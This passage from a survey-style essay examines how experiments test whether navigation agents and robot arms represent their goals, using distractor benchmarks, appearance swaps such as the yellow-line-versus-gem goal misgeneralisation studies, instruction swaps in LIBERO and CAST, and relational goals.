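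Newer benchmarks include distractors as standard. *Context-Nav* (Jang and Kim, 2026) compares a benchmark that may include other objects of the target's category with CoIN-Bench, which always includes several. UniGoal, an earlier system, succeeded in 20.2% of runs on the first benchmark and between 2.6% and 3.9% on the three parts of CoIN-Bench. In an example from *OmniNav* (2026), UniGoal searches for a particular brown wooden chair, reaches a suitable area and stops at a different chair.

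*GG-Nav* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reported the highest scores in its comparison both for finding any object of a category and for finding a particular one. In the second task, the robot receives an instruction such as "search for the chair" and may ask questions to find out which chair is meant. The table shows success rates, and its CoIN-Bench column covers the part of that benchmark that uses familiar objects.

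| System | Any object of the category (HM3D) | One particular object (VL-LN) | One particular object (CoIN-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | 63.6% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| InternVLA-N1 | 69.2% | 25.4% | 17.6% |
| GG-Nav | 72.3% | 42.0% | 30.0% |

On the other two parts of CoIN-Bench, GG-Nav scored 31.9% and 19.6%.

VLFM is a partly goal-blind baseline for the VL-LN test because it searches for a kind of object rather than a particular one and cannot ask questions. GG-Nav's 33-point lead over VLFM probably comes from better exploration and stopping as well as better information about the goal. A fairer baseline would be GG-Nav itself without answers to its questions.

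The number of distractors cannot fully explain VLFM's score on CoIN-Bench. If VLFM reached an object of the right category in 60% of runs and picked at random among five such objects, one of them the target, it would succeed 12% of the time, far above its actual 0.5%. The benchmarks differ in other ways, and the order in which a robot meets the objects may also matter. *ProCompNav* (2026) points out that category-search methods are designed to reach any instance, but the first one the robot sees may not be the target. If a distractor is usually closer to the start, a robot that stops at the first match will usually fail.

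A low score in a room full of chairs is poor evidence that a robot simply heads for chairs, because many failures have nothing to do with choosing the wrong object. Of GG-Nav's 290 failures on VL-LN, 137 occurred because the target never came into view. In another 103, the target appeared but the system never identified it. In 18 more, the robot ended within a metre of the target but not within the 25 centimetres required for success.

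High scores are also hard to interpret when the robot can ask for help. In GG-Nav's training examples, the robot asks a question whenever it sees a new candidate and gets an answer from a program that knows the target. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) similarly gives the agent an instruction such as "Find a laptop" and requires it to identify the right laptop by interacting. An agent could do well by approaching each laptop in turn, asking whether it is the right one, and stopping when the answer is yes. The program that answers would be distinguishing the goal from the distractors, and the agent would need only a cue that picks out laptops.

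GG-Nav can do more than this in at least some cases. In one example, several similar chairs stood around a table and a human told the robot which one to find. The robot kept track of that chair as it moved and stopped beside it, and it did the same when the human named a different chair. Some part of the system must have retained the human's answer. But these are selected examples, and in 15 runs on VL-LN the system lost track of a target it had already identified.

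*PInVerify* (2026) studies the end of the search, when an agent moves around an object and judges whether it matches a description. In one example, an agent looking for a red and grey camera views a black one from three viewpoints and correctly rejects it. In another, a trained agent examines a laptop that is not the target. It is unsure about four attributes and tries to find a better viewpoint, but stays where it is. It then confirms all seven attributes, including the brand, from essentially the same image. This agent checked the laptop against the full description, but did so badly. Another agent might accept any laptop, and both mistakes would count equally in a success rate.

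## Changing how the goal looks while it stays the goal

If the goal always looks the same, an agent can find it by appearance no matter how many distractors an experimenter adds. An appearance swap prevents this by changing how the goal looks while keeping the same object as the goal. In the T-junction maze, painting the yellow block blue leaves an approach-yellow policy with nothing to approach. This counts as a failure only if something other than colour makes the blue block still the goal.

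### What keeps a repainted goal the same goal

In the T-junction maze, the instruction does this job, because "go to the block" picks out the block whatever its colour.

A hummingbird can rely on a flower's place rather than its look. *Taking an insect-inspired approach to bird navigation* describes a rufous hummingbird returning to a flower it drank from 15 minutes earlier, which has since been moved 1 metre. The bird hovers at the old spot, looks around and leaves, although a flower that looks the same is still in the meadow. Experimenters who want hummingbirds to learn a flower's look must therefore make its place useless as a cue. In *Size is relative*, experimenters trained birds on a yellow artificial flower and moved it by increasing distances.

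An object can also remain the goal because of what it does. A key painted green, for example, still opens the door. Some tests on Atari games therefore recolour objects without changing the rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that colour changes hardly affected symbolic agents, which work from a description of the objects instead of raw pixels, but that most changes to the gameplay made them fail. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), agents that received masks showing where the objects were also kept playing well after a change of appearance. Both results are little evidence about the agents' goals, because the preprocessing had already handled the colour change before the agent chose a move.

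Finally, an observer may have watched the object change. Someone who sees a painter turn the yellow block blue knows it is the same block. *Cognitive Metaphysics* describes an experiment in which children aged 3 to 6 put a favourite toy into a machine that seemed to duplicate it. Most then chose the toy they believed was the original, so they cared about its history as well as its visible properties.

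Colour, place and history can conflict as ways of identifying the goal. Suppose the yellow goal block turns blue and moves, and a new yellow block appears in its old place. The new block has the goal's original colour and place, but the old block has its history. The experimenter has to decide which block counts as the goal, and the agent needs some way of knowing which one that is.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

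Langosco and colleagues changed the goal's appearance without giving the agent any way of knowing. In training, each maze contained a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, they replaced it with two randomly placed objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent usually pursued the gem, doing so 89% of the time (n = 102) when it didn't have to pass through the red line to get there.

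They don't mention a matching exclusion for mazes where the gem lay on the only route to the line. If they scored each run by the first object the agent touched, an agent heading for the line would have counted as choosing the gem in those mazes, so 89% may be slightly too high.

The more basic difficulty is that the only object in every training maze was a yellow line. An agent that sought yellow things would have earned the same reward as one that sought lines, so even perfect training would not favour one over the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent to minimise its worst shortfall from the best possible reward rather than to maximise its average reward, but this would not help either unless some training mazes separated colour from shape.

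An unannounced swap is therefore not a fair test of whether an agent represents its goal. An agent whose goal was "something yellow" would go to the gem, and so would a policy that approaches yellow without representing anything. If an agent's goal was exactly "a yellow line", neither test object would satisfy it, and whatever the agent did next would be a guess about what the experimenters wanted. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems.

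The test still shows which feature controls behaviour, and a designer may need to know this even if the test is unfair to the agent. Real environments change without warning. A self-driving car that has seen only yellow school buses may one day meet a red one, and a mistake would matter to its passengers even though the training data were ambiguous.

### More than a thousand retrained agents

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek tried to explain why the agent preferred the gem. They first found a flaw in the original images. The software shrank each maze from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent saw it, which left only two or three pixels per square in mazes 25 squares wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

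A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and an agent that sees neither is equally likely to reach either one first. An agent would then see only the gem in 40% of mazes, both objects in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. With no preference, it would reach the gem first in $0.4 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 65\%$ of mazes. If it always pursued a visible gem and never responded to the red line, it would reach the gem first in $0.8 + 0.1 = 90\%$. The reported 89% is close to this second figure, so missing lines alone probably don't explain the result. But they make it harder to interpret, because an agent that ignores the red line behaves just like one that cannot see it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that the agent may have learned a rule for mazes in which the goal was invisible, such as following the left wall.

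They then built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and newly drawn objects in pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. As before, the first agent they trained preferred a yellow gem to a red line, this time with both objects clearly visible.

To check that agents could still navigate after a swap, they measured episode length. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach a goal, while a random one took 96. Because a random agent usually arrives before the 500-step limit, success rates would have shown much less. They measured preference by which object the agent touched first and, given the accidental contact rate of about 20% in their invisible-object check, treated choosing an object in 80% of runs as a full preference. (This 20% is unrelated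 to the share of levels in which shrinking hid the gem.)

In their main experiment, they trained 100 agents on a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several navigated well and had no preference. Many agents preferred the line when it was green instead of red, and some navigated less well when it was blue.

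The proposed explanation depends on how computers store colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and training rewards each method equally. On a black background, an agent that used only one channel would see the following objects.

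| Objects in the test maze | Seen through the red channel | Seen through the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | both | gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | gem only | both |
| Red line and green line | red line only | green line only |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds to test this idea. Roughly equal numbers preferred a red line and a green line when choosing between them, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they used both channels. In a regression, each agent's preference for the green line over the red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$). This fits the channel explanation, since an agent using only the green channel cannot see the red line in either test.

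But the channels cannot explain every choice. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent using only that channel would have no reason to prefer the line. Shape might explain such a preference, because only the line has the shape of the training goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest a similar explanation for one unusual agent, which preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem.

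Another of their results remains unexplained. They trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal, and expected no misgeneralisation. When these agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. Both objects are visible in the red channel, so it would have made sense for each agent to be indifferent, but the theory does not explain why different agents would favour different objects.

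### What the random seed changes

Retraining an agent with only a different random seed could change which object it preferred without affecting its ability to navigate. A preference for colour in one trained agent may be specific to that agent, so it is weak evidence about the training method.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than a random agent when both objects were lines in a single channel's colour. With 1,000 test mazes per pair, the standard error of an agent's preference is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so the first agent's strong preference is not sampling noise.

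Small studies will usually miss outliers this rare. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, a researcher has about a 2% chance of seeing one after training 10 agents and about an 18% chance after training 100.

Some agents also seemed to rely on route habits. In mazes where both objects were invisible, they still needed only 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know what they were doing, but the agents must have had some way of searching that did not require seeing a goal. Adding a test with no visible object to an appearance swap takes little extra effort and shows how well the agent does once the swap has made the goal unrecognisable.

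### Why some agents followed colour and others shape

Brown and Young's agents generally leaned toward shape. Their experiment differed from the other two in several ways at once.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training goals | yellow line | yellow, red or white line | 12 combinations of colour and shape |
| Width of a maze square in the agent's image | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | about 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
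| Network | convolutional (IMPALA design) | convolutional (IMPALA design) | convolutional (NatureCNN design) |
| Agents per training setup | several | 100 or 512 | 1 |
| Usual preference | colour | colour, but it varied with the seed | shape, with exceptions |

Image size probably contributed to the first result. In the largest mazes, the line and the gem covered only one to four coloured pixels when visible, enough to show a colour but hardly a shape. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents chose a yellow gem over a red line in mazes whose squares were almost as large as those in Brown and Young's.

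The choice of objects matters. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the plus and the ring each have a learning rate of about 6.1, which is higher than the rates for red and blue, but the diamond's rate is lower than both colours'. A study that used only red diamonds could have concluded that agents follow colour. Langosco and colleagues used only a line and a gem, and nobody has measured how salient those shapes are compared with a cross or a ring.

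The background may matter too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that replacing the textures with black made the red-line and green-line results much more alike, and that a grey background removed the difference. On black, pure red and pure green objects have no channel in common, so repainting a red line green makes it invisible to an agent that relies on the red channel. On a white floor, both would appear as dark shapes in the blue channel, and any other pair of the pure colours would also share a channel. An agent could then recognise a cross after a change of colour without learning anything general about shape. Brown and Young's floor cannot have been black, because the walls were. If it was white, this could explain part of their result, but no experiment has tested this.

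The agents that followed colour also had convolutional networks, which weakens Brown and Young's explanation that convolutional networks are biased towards shape. Some difference between the two designs could still be responsible. Testing this would require training both on the same mazes, with the same objects and many seeds.

The average covers so many of Brown and Young's agents that chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain it, unless most of the seeds shifted the preference in the same direction. The experiments show that neither colour nor shape is always preferred, and that the objects, the background and the seed can each change the preference. How much each contributed to the disagreement between the studies is still unknown.

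### A fair version of the test

A fair swap gives the agent enough information to tell which object is still the goal. The experimenter could tell the agent or let it watch the object change. Watching is more demanding because the agent must keep track of the goal on its own.

1. Place two objects of different colours and shapes in each maze. At the start of the episode, make one of them flash to mark it as the goal. Choose it at random, so that neither its look nor its place predicts the reward.
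2. Give the agent a memory. The networks of Langosco and colleagues received one image at a time and had no memory, so they could not have used anything they had seen earlier.
3. In some training episodes, change the objects' colours, shapes or positions in full view, and continue to reward the agent for reaching the object that flashed. Training then specifies that the goal survives such changes.
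4. Keep some colours and shapes out of these training changes and use them in the test. First check that the agent can see them and reach them when they are alone in a maze.
5. In the test, have the two objects exchange looks, places, both or neither, and record which one the agent reaches first.

The table shows what four policies would do, assuming that they make no errors.

| Change the agent watches | Always approaches yellow | Remembers the marked look | Remembers the marked place | Tracks the marked object |
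|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | goal half the time | goal | goal | goal |
| Looks exchanged | goal half the time | distractor | goal | goal |
| Places exchanged | goal half the time | goal | distractor | goal |
| Both exchanged | goal half the time | distractor | distractor | goal |

The first column assumes that one of the objects is always yellow. The last row is the most informative. When the objects exchange both looks and places, the final scene is identical to the first, but the goal now has the other object's look and place. An agent that succeeds both with and without this double exchange must therefore be using what it saw earlier. Repeating the test without the flash should reduce its score to half.

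The two middle policies fail some of these tests even though they keep a record of the goal. An agent that remembers "yellow" because the yellow object flashed has a state that varies between episodes and guides its choice, but that state records the goal's appearance rather than which object it is. The random flash therefore tests whether the agent keeps track of a goal at all, and the exchanges test how it identifies that goal. To show that an agent fully meets the working definition of a goal representation, the experimenter would also have to change the agent's internal record directly and see whether the agent changes course.

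No published navigation experiment seems to include all of these steps, although several include some. Experiments with robots that follow people come closest. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) describes a system in which a user selects one of the people in view. The robot then finds that person in each new frame and updates its stored description of how they look. In *CARPE-ID* (2023), people changed their appearance while a robot followed them through a laboratory where others were working. The robot followed the right person in all 10 runs, which involved five people and covered 837 metres in total. This is encouraging, but with only 10 runs, the true failure rate could still be up to about 26% (at 95% confidence).

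The test would have been harder if a colleague had put on the target's old clothes. *Following Closely* (2022) uses one dataset with changes of clothes and another with similarly dressed people. In *Person Re-Identification for Robot Person Following with Online Continual Learning* (2023), Ye, Zhao and colleagues report that their robot recognised its target more accurately than earlier systems, despite severe changes in the target's appearance and the presence of people who looked similar. Engineers designed these robots to store a description of the target. Their success shows that such a description can still identify someone whose appearance has changed, but not whether an agent would learn to keep one from rewards alone.

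Shell-game studies isolate the tracking part of the test. A ball is hidden under one of several identical cups, which then swap places. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) introduced VET-Bench, a set of shell-game videos in which no single frame reveals where the ball is, so a model must use the history. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that models stay near chance when they answer directly, and that models that reason at length fail on long games. A model they modified to carry information forward from frame to frame scored 100% on VET-Bench. After training on games of up to 30 swaps, it also solved 99% of games with 50 swaps. These models only watch and answer, so they never have to reach the cup, and the cups' appearance never changes.

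Changes that happen out of sight are harder. *OVMAN* (2026) tests whether an agent can recognise the same object across two visits. Agents were particularly weak at telling a new object from one that had moved, with a success rate of 18.5%. Adding appearance features did not help, and the score for that part of the benchmark went from 67.6% to 67.1%. If the agent has not seen the change and nothing else identifies the object, failing to recognise it is weak evidence about whether the agent has a goal.

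*AXIOM* (2025) comes closest to testing an announced swap in an agent that learns to play games. The experimenters changed the objects' colours partway through training and edited the agent's model of the game to treat colour as unreliable. With this edit, the colour change had no effect in some games, such as Explode, where shape is enough to identify the objects. The edit made no difference in Hunt, because rewards and obstacles have the same shape and the agent had no other way to tell them apart. The researchers suggest that it could learn to use an object's position or movement instead.

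## Changing the instruction while the scene stays the same

Another control keeps the scene and changes only the request, the reverse of an appearance swap. The experimenter returns the agent to the same starting point in the same layout, leaves every object where it was, and asks for the ball instead of the block. At the start of both runs, the agent's inputs differ only in the instruction, so any difference in its first moves comes from the instruction or from chance.

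A deterministic policy that ignores the instruction makes exactly the same moves when only the instruction changes. If the policy chooses partly at random, it produces the same distribution of moves under each instruction, which the experimenter can check by running each one several times.

This also limits how often such a policy can succeed. Suppose the scene contains $k$ objects, the experimenter asks for each equally often, and $p_i$ is the probability that the policy reaches object $i$ first. Its success rate is

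$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \le \frac{1}{k}$$

because only one object can come first. The ceiling is 50% with two objects and 10% with ten. It applies only if the score depends on which object the agent reaches first or where it stops. A wall follower that eventually touches everything would beat it under a looser rule.

### Why training can leave the instruction unused

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, networks that first learn from images and text and then learn to output movements. They usually learn by imitation, from recordings that pair a camera view and an instruction with what the robot did. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this training can fail through posterior collapse, in which the model learns to ignore the instruction and infers both the task and the movement from what it sees.

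Suppose a training set has two scenes. In every kitchen recording, the instruction is "go to the fridge" and the robot goes to the fridge. In every hallway recording, the instruction is "go to the door" and the robot goes to the door. A policy that uses the instruction fits all the recordings, but so does one that heads for the fridge in any kitchen and for the door in any hallway. Training therefore doesn't favor the first policy, and the second needs only the camera images, which the robot must process anyway to avoid obstacles.

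Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as an inequality:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction $\ell$ reveals about the movement $a$ beyond what the view $v$ reveals. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given only the view. In the two-scene example, the view determines the instruction, so both sides are zero. If the instruction in half the kitchen recordings were to go to the sink instead, the right side would be 1 bit in the kitchen, and a policy that ignored the instruction would be wrong in at least half of those recordings. If only 5% had the sink instruction, the uncertainty would be about 0.29 bits and the policy could be wrong in as few as 5% of the recordings, an error rate that might persist through training.

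When both sides are zero, the recordings neither reward nor penalise using the instruction, and some models trained on such scenes do respond to it. Lian and colleagues' conclusion that the pairing of scenes with tasks prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction is therefore too strong.

### One added sentence in a navigation route

In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) changed the instruction at a single point on a route. They took written directions for routes through scans of real houses and kept only the text that described the path up to that point. They moved the agent along that path regardless of its predictions, then recorded the probability it gave to each possible next move. They repeated the run with one sentence added to the end of the text, such as "Turn left and walk forward". Comparing the probabilities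 let them detect shifts too small to change the agent's first choice.

They kept only places where the agent could move in the requested direction and in at least two others, which left between 3,091 and 6,745 tests per direction. The table shows by how many percentage points the added sentence raised the probability of moving in the requested direction. It covers HAMT, which was close to the best agent at the time, and a version of EnvDrop, an older agent.

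| Added instruction | HAMT | EnvDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | 16 | 8 |
| Turn left and walk forward | 38 | 36 |
| Turn right and walk forward | 44 | 34 |
| Turn around and walk forward | 16 | 0 |
| Turn around and go to your right | 43 | 0 |
| Turn around and go to your left | 48 | 0 |

HAMT clearly uses directional words, but it kept some probability on moving forward whatever the instruction. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its training routes, where the heading changed by less than 15 degrees in 34% of steps. HAMT therefore follows instructions but still has the forward bias that earlier goal-blind baselines exploited.

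Even where EnvDrop scored zero, it sometimes responded to a word in the instruction. When told to turn around and go right, it often went right without turning around.

Naming an object had much less influence. Yang and colleagues ran 839 tests with the sentence "Walk towards the" followed by the name of an object within 3 metres. The sentence raised the probability that HAMT moved within 15 degrees of the object's direction by only 6.9 percentage points. A simple rule that favours moving nearly straight ahead had a similar spread of errors.

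Even 6.9 points probably overstates the effect of the object's name. An instruction that breaks off partway through a route implies that the agent should stop. HAMT's probability of stopping fell from about 65% without the extra sentence to 37% with it, so its probability of moving rose from 35% to 63%, a factor of 1.8. Moves toward the object had an average probability of 12% with the sentence, which implies about 5% without it. If the sentence had made the agent more likely to move but hadn't affected its direction, that 5% would have risen to about 9%. Roughly 4 of the 6.9 points may therefore come from the word "walk", leaving about 3 for the object. Asking for the chair and then for the table from the same spot would avoid this problem, because both sentences tell the agent to walk.

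The directional results don't have this weakness. Without the extra sentence, HAMT moved roughly forward when it moved at all, so if the sentence had only made it more likely to move, it would have gone forward rather than left, right or back.

### Adding the requests that the recordings lack

If posterior collapse comes from having one request per scene, the remedy is to add more requests for each scene. Recording them would be expensive, so Glossop and colleagues developed CAST, a method that generates them from existing recordings.

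1. A program splits each recording wherever the robot's heading changes sharply and labels each piece with a basic command, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looks at the images and writes instructions that fit what the robot actually did.
3. At the points between pieces, the same model proposes other instructions the robot could have followed, each with a matching basic command. Where the robot turned right into a hallway, for example, it might propose going left to a door.
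4. A small policy that has learned only the basic commands produces eight steps of movement for the new command. These steps become an alternative ending to the recording.

The final training set contained 16,000 recordings with 65,000 instructions, plus 86,000 alternative movements. The same view now appears with different instructions and movements, so a policy that ignores the instruction can no longer match all the movements.

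Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower bound to set beside Lian and colleagues' upper bound. Let $c$ be the basic command. Since $c$ can be worked out from the movement, it cannot carry more information about the instruction than the movement does. Therefore

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \ge H(c \mid v) - H(c \mid \ell, v)$$

With one command per view, the right side is zero. With three equally common commands, each implied by its own instructions, it is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. These values describe the data, not what a network will learn from them, and Glossop and colleagues call the link to their method heuristic. The generated data were also noisy. Human judges accepted only about 70% of the alternative instructions, and often rejected the others because the new movement would probably have ended in a collision.

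Glossop and colleagues tested two versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model, one trained with the alternatives and one without. Each version controlled a small wheeled robot with a forward-facing camera in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, and was tested on 27 instructions, five times each. They put the gain at 27%, but by their counts for the individual instructions it was larger, from 23 successes in 135 trials (17%) to 68 (50%). The version trained without the alternatives navigated well but mostly ignored the instruction.

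Better driving could account for part of an overall gain, so testing different instructions in the same scene gives better evidence that the robot follows them. For instructions such as "Move to the orange chair", the experimenters put objects on opposite sides in front of the robot. Indoors, the model trained with alternatives reached the right object in 21 of 30 trials, compared with 5 of 30 for the other version. A policy that ignored the instruction would on average succeed in at most half of such trials, so the instruction very probably affected where the robot went.

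The results for "left of" and "right of" are much weaker. Across a chair, a pole and a pillar, the model trained with alternatives succeeded in 13 of 30 trials and the other version in 12, while a policy that always passed on the same side would have succeeded in 15. Ten of the second version's successes came at the pillar, where it succeeded in all five trials on each side. If every trial began from the same position, a policy that ignored the instruction would succeed in all ten with probability at most $(\tfrac12)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Either this version could follow both instructions at the pillar, or something other than the instruction differed between the trials.

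The better model also had trouble keeping to its task. On six of the instructions, it succeeded in 63% of trials when the hallway was clear but in only about 40% when a person walked in front of it. It often avoided the person and then didn't resume what it had been doing.

### Robot arms that carry out the old task

Unlike a robot navigating a building, a robot arm reaching across a table usually has every object in view from the start and no corridors to navigate, but it has to grasp what it reaches. Experiments with arms are useful here because LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, makes it easy to change the instruction without changing the scene.

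In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave models a blank instruction. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as it had with the original instruction on the group of tasks that involve picking up a particular object. The researchers then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task.

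In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a task in which a robot arm is instructed to put salad dressing in a basket, and replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx". The arm made nearly the same movements and still picked up the salad dressing. When they kept the instruction but replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the salad dressing and put nothing in its place, the arm grasped at the empty spot.

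Testing an agent with a meaningless instruction gives weaker evidence that it ignores instructions than testing it with a changed one. An agent that follows clear instructions perfectly could still do its usual task when it receives "xxx", because "xxx" names no alternative. But it would not do its usual task when someone asks for the tomato sauce and the sauce is on the table.

Lian and colleagues trained a model on images alone as a goal-blind baseline. The table compares its success rates with those of a model that also received instructions.

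| Test | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 kitchen tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In every row but the last, a model can largely infer the task from the scene. In LIBERO Goal, the same arrangement of objects goes with several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. If all ten tasks shared one scene, a policy without instructions could succeed at most 10% of the time, and the image-only model scored 9.8%. The other model's 97.4% shows that a network can learn to use the instruction when its training data require it.

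CAST had a similar effect on a real robot arm. With only the relevant objects on the table, the version trained with alternative instructions succeeded in 35 of 60 trials, and the version trained without them succeeded in 32. With distractors added, the first version still succeeded in 35, but the second succeeded in only 19. The second version put a mushroom on a plate in 8 of 10 trials when asked to, but never succeeded in putting it in a pot or on a cloth. A fixed preference for the plate would produce these results, although Glossop and colleagues report that the arm often wavered between destinations.

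### Moving the target or asking for something else

When an arm reaches for the spot where an object used to be, the familiar scene may have triggered a familiar movement, or the object's name in the instruction may have triggered a movement to where the object stood in training. Moving the object does not separate these explanations, because both predict a reach to the same spot.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, used a second change to separate them. They tested six models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one condition, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the models never closed the gripper on the moved object, and went to its old position in 796 of 800 runs. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

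In the other condition, the scene stayed as it was in training, but the instruction named a different object in it. That object had stood somewhere else in its own training task. The gripper could therefore go to the scene's usual target, to the named object's position from its own training task, or to the object itself.

| Model | Runs | Scene's usual target | Requested object's training place | Requested object |
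|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA repeated the same behaviour in every run, as a policy that ignores the request must. The three π models went somewhere new when the request changed, so they would have passed a test that checked only whether behaviour changed. But they closed on the requested object only twice in 600 runs. The instruction determined where they went, but it did so by triggering a remembered location.

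The mix of training tasks may explain part of this difference. A model trained only on scenes with one task each can succeed without using the instruction, but adding LIBERO Goal to the training makes the instruction necessary. Even then, the model could succeed by memorizing a location for each instruction, because the objects in LIBERO Goal stay in roughly the same places. Confirming this explanation would take an experiment that varies only the training tasks.

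Zhang and colleagues also looked inside π0.5 to see whether it could locate the moved object at all. The instruction can affect the model's movements through the parts of the network that process the image, or it can act directly on the parts that produce movement. The researchers blocked one route at a time in 200 runs with a moved target. Under a stricter count, which left out cases where the object had moved to another task's usual target position, the intact model reached the moved object 29 times. Blocking the route through image processing reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

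π0.5 used the object's current position, but the direct route often steered it back to the old one. In the original scenes, both routes lead to the same place, so ordinary tests would never have revealed the conflict. The model reached the object in 199 of 200 runs in those scenes even without the direct route.

### What a successful change of request leaves open

If an agent in a fixed scene reliably goes to whichever object the experimenter names, its behaviour depends on the request, so neither a route habit nor a fixed set of salience weights can explain it. Something inside the agent must also change with the request and send it to different places, as a goal representation would.

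But the test does not show what that internal difference specifies. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) reports that reversing words such as "left" and "right", or removing the instruction, strongly affected the movements that π0.5 and another model predicted. Naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little effect. Wulff and Cangelosi compared all the predictions with the original demonstration, and they note that this shows whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets the instruction correctly.

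At the T-junction, an agent could pass with a two-entry lookup table that links "block" to approaching yellow and "ball" to approaching red. It would make the same turns as the instruction policy for both requests, but it would fail if the experimenter painted the block blue, because its entry for "block" specifies only something yellow. Other tables could link a word to a place, as the π models' behaviour suggests, or to a movement, as with EnvDrop and the word "right".

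Changing the scene as well as the request can expose an agent that relies on a table pairing each request with a place, a movement or a colour. Moving the objects makes a table of places fail, and turning the agent to face another way makes a table of movements fail. Repainting the objects makes a table of colours fail, provided the agent can still tell which object is the block. The experimenter should make every request in every altered scene, because an agent that always went to the block would look competent if the only request after repainting were for the block.

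New combinations of familiar words are a weaker test than they appear. Suppose an agent has followed requests for a red cross and a blue ring, and is then asked for a red ring. If "red" adds weight to red things and "ring" adds weight to rings, the scoring rule for cue approach picks the right object on the first try. The instruction sets the weights, and the agent only approaches whatever scores highest. The rule fails on a request for "the square in the same row as a blue circle", because it gives two identical squares the same score wherever the circle is.

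## Goals defined by relations between objects

"The red square in the same row as a blue circle" is a relational goal, because an agent can identify it only by looking at other objects too. The maze may also contain an identical red square elsewhere, which the agent can't distinguish from the goal by colour, shape or size.

In an open grid with five rows and seven columns, a policy that approaches red will reach the goal if there is only one red square. Now suppose the grid has two identical red squares, one in row 2, column 7 and the other in row 4, column 1. The agent starts in row 3, column 4, four steps from each. If the blue circle is in row 2, column 1, the goal is the upper square. Moving the circle to row 4, column 7 makes the lower square the goal, although neither square has changed in appearance or position.

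The scoring rule for cue approach gives the two squares the same total in both scenes, and a preference for certain places doesn't help either. A policy that ignores the circle behaves the same way in both scenes, so it averages at most 50%. The same limit applies to a policy that ignores which of two objects the instruction names.

A policy that goes to the red square nearest the blue circle also uses the circle, but not the rows. It fails in both scenes because the circle is two steps from the wrong square and six from the right one. It would have succeeded every time if the experimenter had always put the circle beside the goal, so experimenters need to control distances as carefully as rows.

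### Standing out is also a relation

Using a relational goal does not always rule out salience as an explanation. Suppose a maze has four squares and the goal is the one whose colour differs from the rest. Square 1 is red and the others are blue, so square 1 is the goal. If the experimenter repaints squares 3 and 4 red, the goal becomes square 2, now the only blue one, even though squares 1 and 2 have kept their colours and positions. A policy that heads for whatever stands out still passes both tests, because what stands out also depends on the surroundings.

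The row test avoids this problem because the two candidate squares are identical and the blue circle is the odd one out. An agent drawn to the most distinctive object would go to the circle before either square.

### gSCAN and the word "small"

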